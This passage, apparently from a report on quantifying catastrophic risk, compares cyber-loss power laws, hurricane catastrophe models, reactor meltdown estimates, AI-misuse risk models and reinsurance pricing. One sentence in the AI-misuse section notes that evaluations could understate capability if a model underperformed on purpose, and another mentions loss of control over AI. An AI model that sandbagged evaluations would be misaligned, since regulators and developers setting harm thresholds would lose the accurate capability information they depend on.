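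The historical record also casts doubt on the model. If MOVEit caused a loss of $1 billion, the model predicts about one event of $10 billion or more in 28 years, but nine occurred between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the total losses fell between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 exceeded ten times the loss from CrowdStrike. Their forecast is plausible if cyber catastrophes have become less common, but it then depends on the next 200 years resembling the last few.

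### An infinite mean and an insurable risk

Henderson and colleagues convert their largest events to dollars by assuming that a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion, so an event 100 times as large costs $200 billion. They consider a loss of that size insurable because five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost over $100 billion each, two of them over $200 billion. An article for the American Academy of Actuaries also concludes that modelled losses from extreme cyber events are generally insurable, although it stresses the uncertainty.

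However, at an exponent of 0.74, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the largest event. If L is the smallest loss considered and H is the ceiling, the mean loss per event is

mean = L × (1 + ((H/L)^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a))

where a is the tail exponent. The table takes L as $2 billion and assumes one event of at least that size every 4.2 years.

| Ceiling on one event | Mean loss per event | Expected loss per year |
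|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $2 trillion | $41 billion | $9.7 billion |
| $20 trillion | $79 billion | $19 billion |

Each tenfold rise in the ceiling roughly doubles the expected loss. At higher ceilings the multiplier falls towards 10^0.26, or about 1.8, so the expected loss keeps growing as the ceiling rises.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different quantities. A 1-in-200-year loss is finite at any tail exponent, and a large industry may be able to pay it. An insurer can also cap its own losses by limiting what it pays on each policy. Society's losses have no such cap, because someone still bears whatever insurance doesn't pay. A regulator could therefore use the study's results to set a limit on the 1-in-200-year loss, but would have to choose a maximum possible loss before setting a limit on expected harm.

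The mean might also be finite without any ceiling if losses follow a lognormal distribution or a power law with a cutoff. Henderson and colleagues give a reason to expect thinner tails, since people respond to a disaster while it is happening. As news of the NotPetya attack spread in 2017, companies not yet infected switched off their computers to protect them. The number of organisations also limits the number of victims, though not the damage each one suffers.

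### What records of AI incidents contain

Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news reports. Few of these reports state losses in money, and the harms they describe range from a chatbot's wrong answer to a death. Estimating a tail exponent from such records requires first putting the harms on a common scale.

Insurers' claims files might eventually provide the missing loss data, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that most of the risk from AI agents now falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies, which do not price it separately. An insurer may therefore pay for a loss caused by an agent without recording it as an AI loss. The report proposes a shared industry database, compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymised reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation.

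The report also constructs an incident-to-usage ratio for frontier AI, which divides an index of incidents by an index of usage. The ratio adjusts for usage because a rise in incidents might mean only that more people are using AI. The report includes checks on how much the result depends on individual components of the indices. But the ratio measures only how often incidents occur for a given amount of use. It would not change if every incident caused a hundred times the loss, so it cannot show whether losses have a heavy tail.

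The report observes that the most severe incidents appear to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This could happen even if the distribution of severity had not changed, because the largest loss is usually larger when there are more incidents. Under a power law, quadrupling the number of incidents makes the typical largest loss four times as large if the exponent is 1, and 2.5 times as large if it is 1.5. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025 alone, so the number of incidents could easily have quadrupled.

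More years of data may help less for AI agents than for bank fraud. According to the same report, the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, losses recorded a year ago came from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can.

### Reasons to expect heavy-tailed AI losses

Without usable records, the case for heavy tails depends on how AI losses might arise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* emphasises that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm many businesses at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an agent's failure. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total should exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the failures come from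 one shared defect, the expected total is the same, but the loss is $1 billion once a century on average.

This is a good reason to expect large accumulated losses, but not necessarily a power law. In the example, the loss is either zero or $1 billion, and it can't go higher. For losses to follow a power law, the number of businesses affected by each shared defect would have to follow one too. Henderson and colleagues suggest that networks of shared technology and supply chains produce this pattern in cyber risk. AI services that rely on the same networks may inherit it. Concentration can also limit the damage, since a provider that notices a defect can fix or withdraw the model for all its customers at once.

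Very large losses may also cause further losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it led to a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. It compares this with the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction and grounded aircraft. If only the largest events set off such a reaction, the tail of total losses is heavier than the tail of direct losses.

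Abrupt jumps in capability may also cause heavy-tailed losses. In the main example of Perrier's toy model, the system's distance from safety grows as the square root of how far a parameter has passed its tipping point. If damage grows as the square of the system's distance from safety, it is proportional to how far the parameter has passed that point, so the losses have a heavy tail only if the parameter does.

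Some insurers doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of the largest AI losses. Gen Re, a reinsurer, compares such losses to betting on drawing an amber marble from an urn with unknown contents. Its examples include a failure in a model that many other systems depend on. On this view, applying a tail exponent from cyber losses to AI losses would be a guess.

An evaluator who has to guess the exponent can still calculate how much the guess affects the mean loss. Suppose the exponent lies somewhere between 0.7 and 1.2, the range Moscadelli found for banks. If the largest possible loss is a million times the smallest, the mean is 37 times higher with an exponent of 0.7 than with 1.2. If the largest is only 100 times the smallest, the means differ by less than a factor of three. A developer may therefore gain more by limiting the damage a system can do, for example by giving an agent access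 only to an account with a small balance, than by estimating the exponent more precisely.

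## Simulation models of disasters, from hurricanes to AI misuse

Banks and cyber insurers fit curves to past losses. For hurricanes and earthquakes, property insurers mostly use catastrophe models instead. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of hypothetical disasters and uses them to produce an exceedance probability curve, which shows how likely losses are to exceed any given amount. The simulated disasters can be far larger than any on record, so the model can provide the kind of estimate needed to set a limit on rare losses. Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI misuse.

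### From storms to a loss curve

A catastrophe model starts with an event set, a list of possible disasters with an annual rate for each. For every event, the model calculates the hazard, such as wind speed, at each building. It then uses the hazard and the building's type of construction to estimate the damage, and applies the terms of each insurance policy to find what the insurer pays.

Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 identical houses on one stretch of coast, each worth $250,000, for a total of $5 billion. Owners pay the first $5,000 of any damage, or $100 million in total when a storm damages every house. The event set has three storms.

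| Storm | Annual rate | Wind speed | Share of value destroyed | Damage | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1 | 95 mph | 3% | $150 million | $50 million |
| Severe | 0.02 | 120 mph | 10% | $500 million | $400 million |
| Extreme | 0.004 | 150 mph | 42% | $2.1 billion | $2 billion |

To draw the curve, the analyst adds up the storms' annual rates, starting with the largest loss. Only the extreme storm costs the insurer $2 billion, so the rate of losses that large is 0.004 a year. Two storms cost at least $400 million, at a combined rate of 0.024, and all three cost at least $50 million, at a combined rate of 0.124. If storms occur at a rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). The exceedance probabilities are therefore 0.4%, 2.4% and 11.7%, and the return periods are about 250, 42 and 9 years.

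Multiplying each payment by its rate and adding the results gives an expected payment of $21 million a year. The extreme storm contributes 38% of that. A harm threshold should instead use expected total damage, about $33 million a year, because owners bear the part that insurance doesn't pay.

Commercial models contain tens of thousands of events, and they give each one a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

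### Why the curve can go past the record

A 30-year record of claims from these houses would have a 49% chance of containing neither the severe nor the extreme storm. The model can include both because it draws on other evidence. Its storm rates are based on hurricanes along the whole coast, including places with few buildings. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, count 159 hurricanes that struck the US mainland between 1900 and 1997, 57 of them in Florida. Engineers estimate damage using the strength of building materials and evidence from houses that storms have wrecked elsewhere.

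The building data describe the coast as it is now. Insured property in Florida's coastal counties grew from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, so claims from earlier decades understate what the same storms would cost later. Losses depend just as much on where a storm lands, and past claims can't show what a different landfall would have cost. *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* (2017), by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimates that a repeat of the 1992 hurricane would cost insurers about $56 billion, and that a similar storm landing eight miles further north would cost over $138 billion.

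Building data also establish the maximum possible loss, which in the example is $4.9 billion for the insurer. Analysts who extrapolate AI losses have to guess the maximum loss.

### What insurers expected from Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion. The previous record was $4.2 billion, from Hurricane Hugo in 1989. A rating agency quoted by Lecomte and Gahagan said many weather experts had believed the worst possible US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. A modeller interviewed by Insurance & Technology recalled that people in the industry had come to think of $7 billion as the maximum.

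These beliefs had little to do with the property on the coast. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) explains that insurers did not track the property they covered and estimated catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected. When premiums were too low, the loss estimates were too.

AIR had sold a hurricane model since 1987. Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR, report that before Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, the model's simulated storms included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, the firm estimated an insured loss of up to $13 billion. Its founder, Karen Clark, recalls in Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that she hardly believed the figure, and that one underwriter at Lloyd's of London asked how much a few mobile homes and an air force base could cost. Weeks later,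 The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) put the insured damage at $7.8 billion. That was 50% below the actual loss, compared with 16% for the top of AIR's range.

Lecomte and Gahagan count nine insurers that failed as a direct result of Hurricane Andrew, and a tenth that failed when it had to help pay the claims the others had left. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives higher counts of at least 11 from official sources and at least 16 from an industry institute. Florida's guarantee fund could raise about $70 million under its normal limit, but the failed companies owed more than $400 million.

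Hurricane Andrew was a good test of the model's damage calculation and building data, but not of its annual rates, because AIR already knew the storm's track and strength when it made the estimate. A single storm is also weak evidence about rates. If one model gives such a storm a return period of 20 years and another gives it 60, a year with such a storm is only three times as likely under the first model.

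In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) argued that the loss from Andrew should have surprised nobody. Andrew was about as intense as Hugo, but Hugo had landed in South Carolina, while Andrew hit a single county with more than half as many people as that entire state. Clark warned that a severe storm in New England could cost more than $20 billion. Six years later, Lecomte and Gahagan still described simulation models as "unproven".

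Hurricane Andrew revealed errors in the models' inputs. Many of the wrecked houses did not comply with the building code, so modellers had to raise their damage estimates. Meteorologists first placed Andrew in category 4, the second-highest class, and later moved it to category 5.

### What Hurricane Katrina exposed

Hurricane Katrina cost private insurers about $41 billion in 2005, but the modelling firms' first estimates went no higher than about $25 billion. The estimates were too low mainly because the levees around New Orleans failed and most of the city flooded. The models simulated wind and, less thoroughly, the surge of seawater, but not levee failure. A model in effect gives zero probability to any disaster missing from its event set.

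Other errors came from the insurers' data. Some insurers had recorded Mississippi's casinos, which stood on barges, as ordinary buildings on land. Repairs also cost more than usual because so many owners needed builders at once.

Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, none because of Katrina. They credit this partly to the spread of catastrophe models. Higher premiums and stricter capital requirements must have helped too, though insurers and rating agencies had used models to set them. An insurer can survive with a model that misses the cause of a disaster if the model gets the size of a very bad year roughly right. Setting a harm threshold requires a more precise model, because the approval of a system may depend on whether a probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 300.

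### Rival models and Florida's reviewers

Modelling firms use much the same public storm records, yet their estimates of the 1-in-100-year loss for the same portfolio can differ by a factor of two. Estimates also change between versions of the same model. When the modelling firm RMS updated its US hurricane model in 2011, the modelled losses of some insurers roughly doubled, although their buildings had not changed. A portfolio could therefore meet a cap on the 1-in-100-year loss under one model and exceed it under another.

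Some of the disagreement is about whether storm rates are stable. Lecomte and Gahagan describe a forecast by the meteorologist William Gray, who thought the United States might be entering an active period in which intense storms would threaten every two years instead of every seven. If all three storms in the example became more frequent by the same proportion, the insurer's expected payment would rise from $21 million to $74 million a year.

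Florida created a public commission in 1995 to review hurricane models. Insurers that use a model to justify their home insurance rates must use one that the commission has accepted. A team of specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computing visits each modeling firm and examines its code and data, including trade secrets. Each firm must also compare its model's results with past claims and run the model on standard sets of houses, so that reviewers can compare rival models on the same inputs. The state has also paid for a public model, developed at Florida International University.

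The commission accepts several models that give different losses for the same houses. Acceptance means that a firm has met the standards and defended its assumptions, not that its figures are correct. A regulator who adopted this system for AI would still have to decide whether a developer may pick the accepted model with the lowest estimate or must meet the threshold under all of them.

### Reactor risk estimates and the count of meltdowns

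Nuclear risk assessments have been tested over a longer period. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that much operation would produce about 0.7 core melts on average.

Five reactor cores had melted by then, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. How badly this contradicts the prediction depends on what an analyst counts.

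| What the analyst counts | Observed | Expected | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor that melted | 5 | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| Each accident once | 3 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Each accident once, without Chernobyl | 2 | At most 0.7 | At most 16% |
| US reactors only | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |

Counting each reactor meltdown separately treats the three at Fukushima as independent, but one tsunami caused them all by cutting power to the cooling systems. Counting accidents instead of reactors avoids this mistake. An estimate of harm must still include all three reactors, because each could release radioactive material.

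Chernobyl could be left out because it was a Soviet design and the study analysed two American plants. A similar argument supports counting only US reactors. Critics reply that regulators in many countries relied on the same methods, and that anyone can find a reason to exclude an accident once it has happened. An analyst could also make the record look worse by adding four partial melts at earlier plants, which would raise the count from five to nine. These occurred at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and two French reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980.

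The worldwide record suggests a rate of about one melt per 2,900 reactor-years, or one per 4,800 if we count accidents instead of melts. These rates are four to seven times the study's estimate, though the US record alone is consistent with it. The error is modest for such a rare event, but it would reverse a decision under a limit of 1 in 10,000. Operators have changed their plants after each accident, so the past rate may overstate the risk from reactors running today.

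### Six steps from a benchmark score to a loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts these methods to estimate how much harm would follow if attackers had an AI model with a given level of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

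The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack can give 560 possibilities, so the researchers keep those that are plausible, common in past data or likely to change with AI. The second step is to divide each scenario into factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each stage of the attack, such as entering a network and spreading through it, given that the earlier stages worked.

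The third step is to use case histories and incident data to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test one reviewer, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but it doesn't show that the remaining estimates were right.

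In the fourth step, the researchers choose tests that indicate how useful a model would be to attackers. They used Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which involves flaws in real software. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. In the sixth step, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts.

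Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in each can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, attempts per group to 25, the success rate to 8%, and the damage per success to $250,000, the expected annual loss triples to $60 million.

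Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 16. A shared error of this kind would arise if tests understated what a model can do, either because evaluators tried too little or because the model underperformed on purpose. Murray and colleagues warn that this would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

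### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No data link a benchmark score to the number of successful crimes, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised estimates. Giving the range and the confidence separately should reduce overconfidence.

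The process is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study's one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. But the correlation between the distance of an expert's guess from the others and the width of the expert's range averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they disagreed more when the hypothetical model was more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, perhaps because these cannot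 exceed 100%.

Experts may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of experts overestimating the risk of one type of failure because a recent case received much attention. It recommends treating expert estimates as a Bayesian prior and updating them as evidence arrives.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

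The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Part of the decrease came from the method. Some baseline ranges stretched much further upwards than downwards, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowered the average even where the experts described little change in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

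### A dollar figure for releasing a model

Anterola and colleagues used the same structure in July 2026 to put different companies' cyber thresholds on one scale. Their formula for each type of attack is

expected harm = attack volume × P(success) × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and global spending on cyber defence. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

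They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For phishing that steals passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which makes $80 billion. They chose the figures for all ten types to add up to $500 billion, so the division is an assumption.

For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate assumes that AI adds 20% more phishing attempts and that 12% of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion a year in losses. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through a public interface. This total is then multiplied by a factor for each way of releasing the model.

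| Type of release | Added harm per year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | $136 billion | $27–272 billion |
| Public access | $68 billion | $14–136 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39 billion | $8–79 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

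The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the $500 billion baseline. The paper uses its own values for the other parameters and treats them as exact. It does not carry out the simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend for the final step.

The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year holds even if these assumptions change a lot. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues took a 60% success rate from the model's results in a simulated network, but multiplying the chances of the separate stages gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. If defenders' use of AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the total would be $30.7 billion. The total could also be too low, because the calculation applies the higher success rate only to the added attempts. Raising the success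 rate of existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12% as well would add $16 billion.

The estimate for vetted customers is much weaker. It depends on the assumption that vetting cuts harm from the least skilled attackers by a factor of 1,000 and from the most skilled by a factor of 11. The paper cites no measurements for either factor. If the true harm were just over three times the central estimate, it would exceed $1 billion.

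### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Acquisition and delivery each have alternative routes, so a model that considers only one route understates the risk. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 14%.

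These models of AI misuse stop before assigning numbers. Sophisticated modern attacks almost never happen, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record against which to correct their estimates.

The closest available measurement comes from Anthropic's trials of people planning an attack with and without a model. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

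### How a product of averages hides the tail

Anterola and colleagues assume that every successful attempt of a given type causes the same harm. Their baseline for ransomware against large companies is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million in harm each, for a total of $100 billion. The table uses the same 25,000 successes and $4 million average, but the harm per success follows a power law.

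| Harm per success | Expected annual harm | Expected losses above $1 billion per year | Annual chance of a loss above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $4 million | $100 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | $100 billion | 1.2 | 1 in 820 |
| Power law, exponent 1.1 | $100 billion | 4.1 | 1 in 39 |

All three cases fall on the same side of any limit on expected harm, although only two of them include a possible catastrophe. Checking a limit on the probability of a catastrophe requires the distribution of harm per success, which the formula leaves out.

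The same problem affects the comparison with $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues take that figure from California's SB 53, where it applies to damage from a single incident, but they compare it with a year's total. They acknowledge the mismatch and point out that most of the total comes from small crimes. In their figures, only two types of attack cost more than $1 billion per success, and these contribute about $0.01 billion of the $67.9 billion total. The calculation almost entirely measures common fraud and extortion, and provides very little information about the catastrophes that the law defines.

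A simulation does not necessarily capture the tail of the loss distribution. In the method of Murray and colleagues, the spread of results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not how much losses vary between attacks or years. A result of "5% above $1 billion" would therefore mean a 5% chance that the long-run average exceeds $1 billion a year, not that losses exceed $1 billion in one year out of 20.

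The method also represents damage with a distribution that has a maximum, which the researchers fit to each expert's range. Its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

An estimate with a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million has a mean of $4 million. If an expert hasn't thought of a $10 billion attack, the simulation will never produce one. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates total risk when losses have fat tails, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

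A modeller could give the harm from each success its own distribution, as hurricane models do for each storm. The simulation would then draw the number of successes in a year and the harm from each one. But someone would have to supply the tail exponent, and in the table, lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 makes a loss above $100 billion about 21 times as likely.

### What hurricanes have that attackers lack

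Hurricane models depend on recurring events. Florida had 57 hurricanes in 98 years, and modelers can test their models against each new one. Cybercrime provides even more events, but criminals hide their failures, many victims hide their losses, and few records show whether AI was involved. Modelers have no events to use for large biological attacks or loss of control over AI.

The mechanism of hurricane damage is also stable. A 120-mph wind exerts the same force on a roof as it did in 1992, whereas the capability that drives AI risk can change within months. Anterola and colleagues use a simulated 32-step network attack, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 in April 2026. Developers have since released newer models, so estimates based on that result already describe an older generation.

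Finally, unlike storms, attackers adapt to defences. If owners strengthen half the roofs in a town, the damage to those houses falls and the rest are no worse off, but attackers who meet a stronger defence can switch to another method or victim. Suppose they can enter a network by phishing 30% of the time and through a software flaw 20% of the time. Trying both independently gives them a 44% chance. Stopping all phishing would cut that to 20% if the attackers changed nothing else, but the chance will fall less if they put the time they save into finding flaws. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not include new defences in any detail and need constant updating as criminals adapt. Their example is the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to encrypt victims' data as well as steal it and now increasingly only steals it.

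Hurricane losses also depend on human behaviour, as Katrina showed. People built the levees, recorded the casinos incorrectly and set the price of repairs, and the hurricane models handled all of these badly. The models were most reliable for wind damage, which depends least on what people do.

### The case for explicit numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree and refine the estimates together. A claim that an AI model does not "significantly" increase risk is hard to disprove, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses don't rise at all, the modellers have to review it. Murray and colleagues also propose publishing predictions before trials that compare attackers with and without AI, so that the results can expose errors.

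The baseline of Anterola and colleagues shows that such checks can work. It assumes 60 attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure and 12 at strategic, national-scale compromise. One attempt in ten succeeds, costing $3 billion for a disruption and $10 billion for a compromise. That implies about seven losses of at least $3 billion every year, or 36 in five years. Henderson and colleagues knew of only four cyber events that cost around $1 billion or more between 2020 and 2024. Their count covers only events with many victims, and governments may conceal some losses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the assumptions for these two categories are too high. The two categories account for only $30 billion of the $500 billion total, so correcting them would barely change the total but would greatly change the tail.

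Some modelling errors are harder to find. Cybercrime changes at the same time as AI models, defences and policing, so a rise in losses would not by itself show that AI caused it. Publishing a number can also do harm if officials treat it as more precise than it is. Murray and colleagues try to prevent this by calling their results illustrative, but setting a threshold requires a figure that someone is willing to act on.

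Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and institutions that keep risk models up to date. Florida's commission already does much of this for hurricanes, and a similar body could review models of AI-enabled cybercrime against each year's losses. For biological attacks, reviewers could check the logic and sources of the estimates, but they might wait decades for an event they could use to test the numbers.

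## How insurers price losses they have never seen

An insurer must turn the loss curve from a catastrophe model into a price, and it loses money if the price is too low. It therefore has a financial stake in the estimate behind its premium, unlike most people who estimate AI harm. If the price of covering an AI system reflected the chance that it causes a catastrophe, a regulator could use the price to help set a threshold or to check whether a system meets one.

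### The price of a layer

Insurers pass part of their risk to other companies, called reinsurers, and usually divide it into layers. A reinsurer that covers $100 million above $400 million pays nothing until the insurer's loss passes $400 million. It then pays the excess, up to $100 million. The price has three parts:

premium = expected loss in the layer + risk loading + expenses

Suppose a storm has a 1% chance each year of using up the whole $100 million layer, and it never causes a smaller payment. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A reinsurer that charged only this amount would break even in the long run but could lose $99 million in any one year, so it adds a risk loading.

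One method sets the loading as a share of the standard deviation of the payment. Here the standard deviation is $100 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or $9.95 million. A loading of 30% of this amount brings the premium to $3.98 million before expenses.

Another method is to charge for capital. Suppose the reinsurer holds an extra $30 million to support the layer, and its shareholders want 10% a year for putting that money at risk. The charge is $3 million, which brings the premium to $4 million before expenses. If expenses are 10% of the final price, that price is about $4.4 million under either method.

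The two methods give very different prices for more remote layers. The table leaves out expenses and keeps the extra capital at $30 million.

| Annual chance of total loss | Expected loss | Premium, standard-deviation loading | Premium, capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $3.98 million | $4.00 million |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $1.05 million | $3.10 million |
| 0.01% | $10,000 | $0.31 million | $3.01 million |

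Under the capital charge, a tenfold drop in the probability of a loss, from 0.1% to 0.01%, lowers the premium by only 3%. Almost all of the premium pays for capital, so very little can be inferred from it about the probability.

Reinsurers also often refuse to sell a remote layer below a minimum rate on line, which is the premium divided by the most the layer can pay. With a minimum of 2%, a $100 million layer costs at least $2 million whether the chance of loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The minimum pays for capital and protects the reinsurer if its model underestimates the chance of loss. Ord and colleagues add an allowance to a safety estimate in case the argument behind it is flawed, which has much the same effect.

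A premium can still give a rough upper bound on the probability of a total loss. A reinsurer that accepts $4 million to cover a $100 million layer presumably thinks that probability is below 4%. But with a minimum rate of 2%, the bound can never fall below 2%, so it can't show whether a risk meets a limit of 10^-6.

### Capital for a 1-in-200 year

Regulation also affects how much capital an insurer must pay for. Under Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200.

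This standard does not depend on how large losses are in the worst year in 200. An insurer whose only risk is a $100 million layer with a 0.4% annual chance of loss has a 1-in-200-year loss of zero. If it adds a second, independent layer with the same chance, its 1-in-200-year loss rises to $100 million, because the chance that at least one layer pays is now about 0.8%, above the 0.5% threshold. Real insurers hold thousands of risks, so their requirements change more smoothly, but those requirements still do not reflect how far losses go past the 1-in-200 level.

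An insurer's shareholders have little reason to charge for those larger losses either. Once claims exceed the company's assets, the shareholders have nothing more to lose, and policyholders or a guarantee fund bear the rest.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds provide the most visible prices for rare disasters. Investors deposit the full amount of cover as collateral. They earn interest on it plus a spread that the insurer pays, and lose some or all of their deposit if a specified disaster occurs. The trade news service Artemis reports that investors held $65.6 billion of these bonds at the end of June 2026 (*Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report*, 2026).

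The market usually quotes a bond's spread as a multiple of its modelled expected loss. Artemis (2026) reports an average spread of 5.98% over the return on collateral at the end of June and an expected loss of 2.31%, which gives a multiple of about 2.6. But Bodoff and Gan (2021) observe that multiples are smaller for bonds with larger expected losses, so no single multiple describes the market well.

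Prices also change for reasons other than risk. Artemis reports that one fund manager's measure of the average spread fell from 6.59% in May 2025 to 5.72% in May 2026. Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* reports that, for new bonds in the first half of 2026, the average spread fell by 0.96 percentage points while the expected loss rose by 0.30 points. The decline continued into the autumn, according to *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026), which covers October, and *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* (Evans, 2026). Investors had plenty of money and competed to lend it, so the falling spreads did not mean that risk was falling.

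Bonds that cover cyberattacks and outages are a closer guide to how investors might price AI risk. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* compares bonds that the insurer Beazley issued in 2024 with its next issue in late 2025. The average modelled expected loss rose from 1.15% to 1.39%, but the average spread fell from 12.25% to 8.83%. A regulator who divided each spread by 2.44, the average multiple for all catastrophe bonds in late 2025, would have inferred that the expected loss fell from 5.0% to 3.6%, when the modelled loss was far lower and had risen.

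Nobody knows how much of the extra spread on cyber bonds reflects a belief that the models understate the risk. Investors may just have wanted a higher return on an unfamiliar product. In Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, the rating agency AM Best suggests that multiples may have fallen partly because the insurers explained their portfolios and models to investors more openly.

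### What insurers charge for ambiguity

Experiments can separate what insurers charge for a risk from what they charge for not knowing its probability. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three surveys in which insurance professionals priced hypothetical risks. The best estimate of the probability of a loss was the same in each version of a risk, but in some versions all experts agreed on it, and in others, which the researchers called ambiguous, they disagreed widely.

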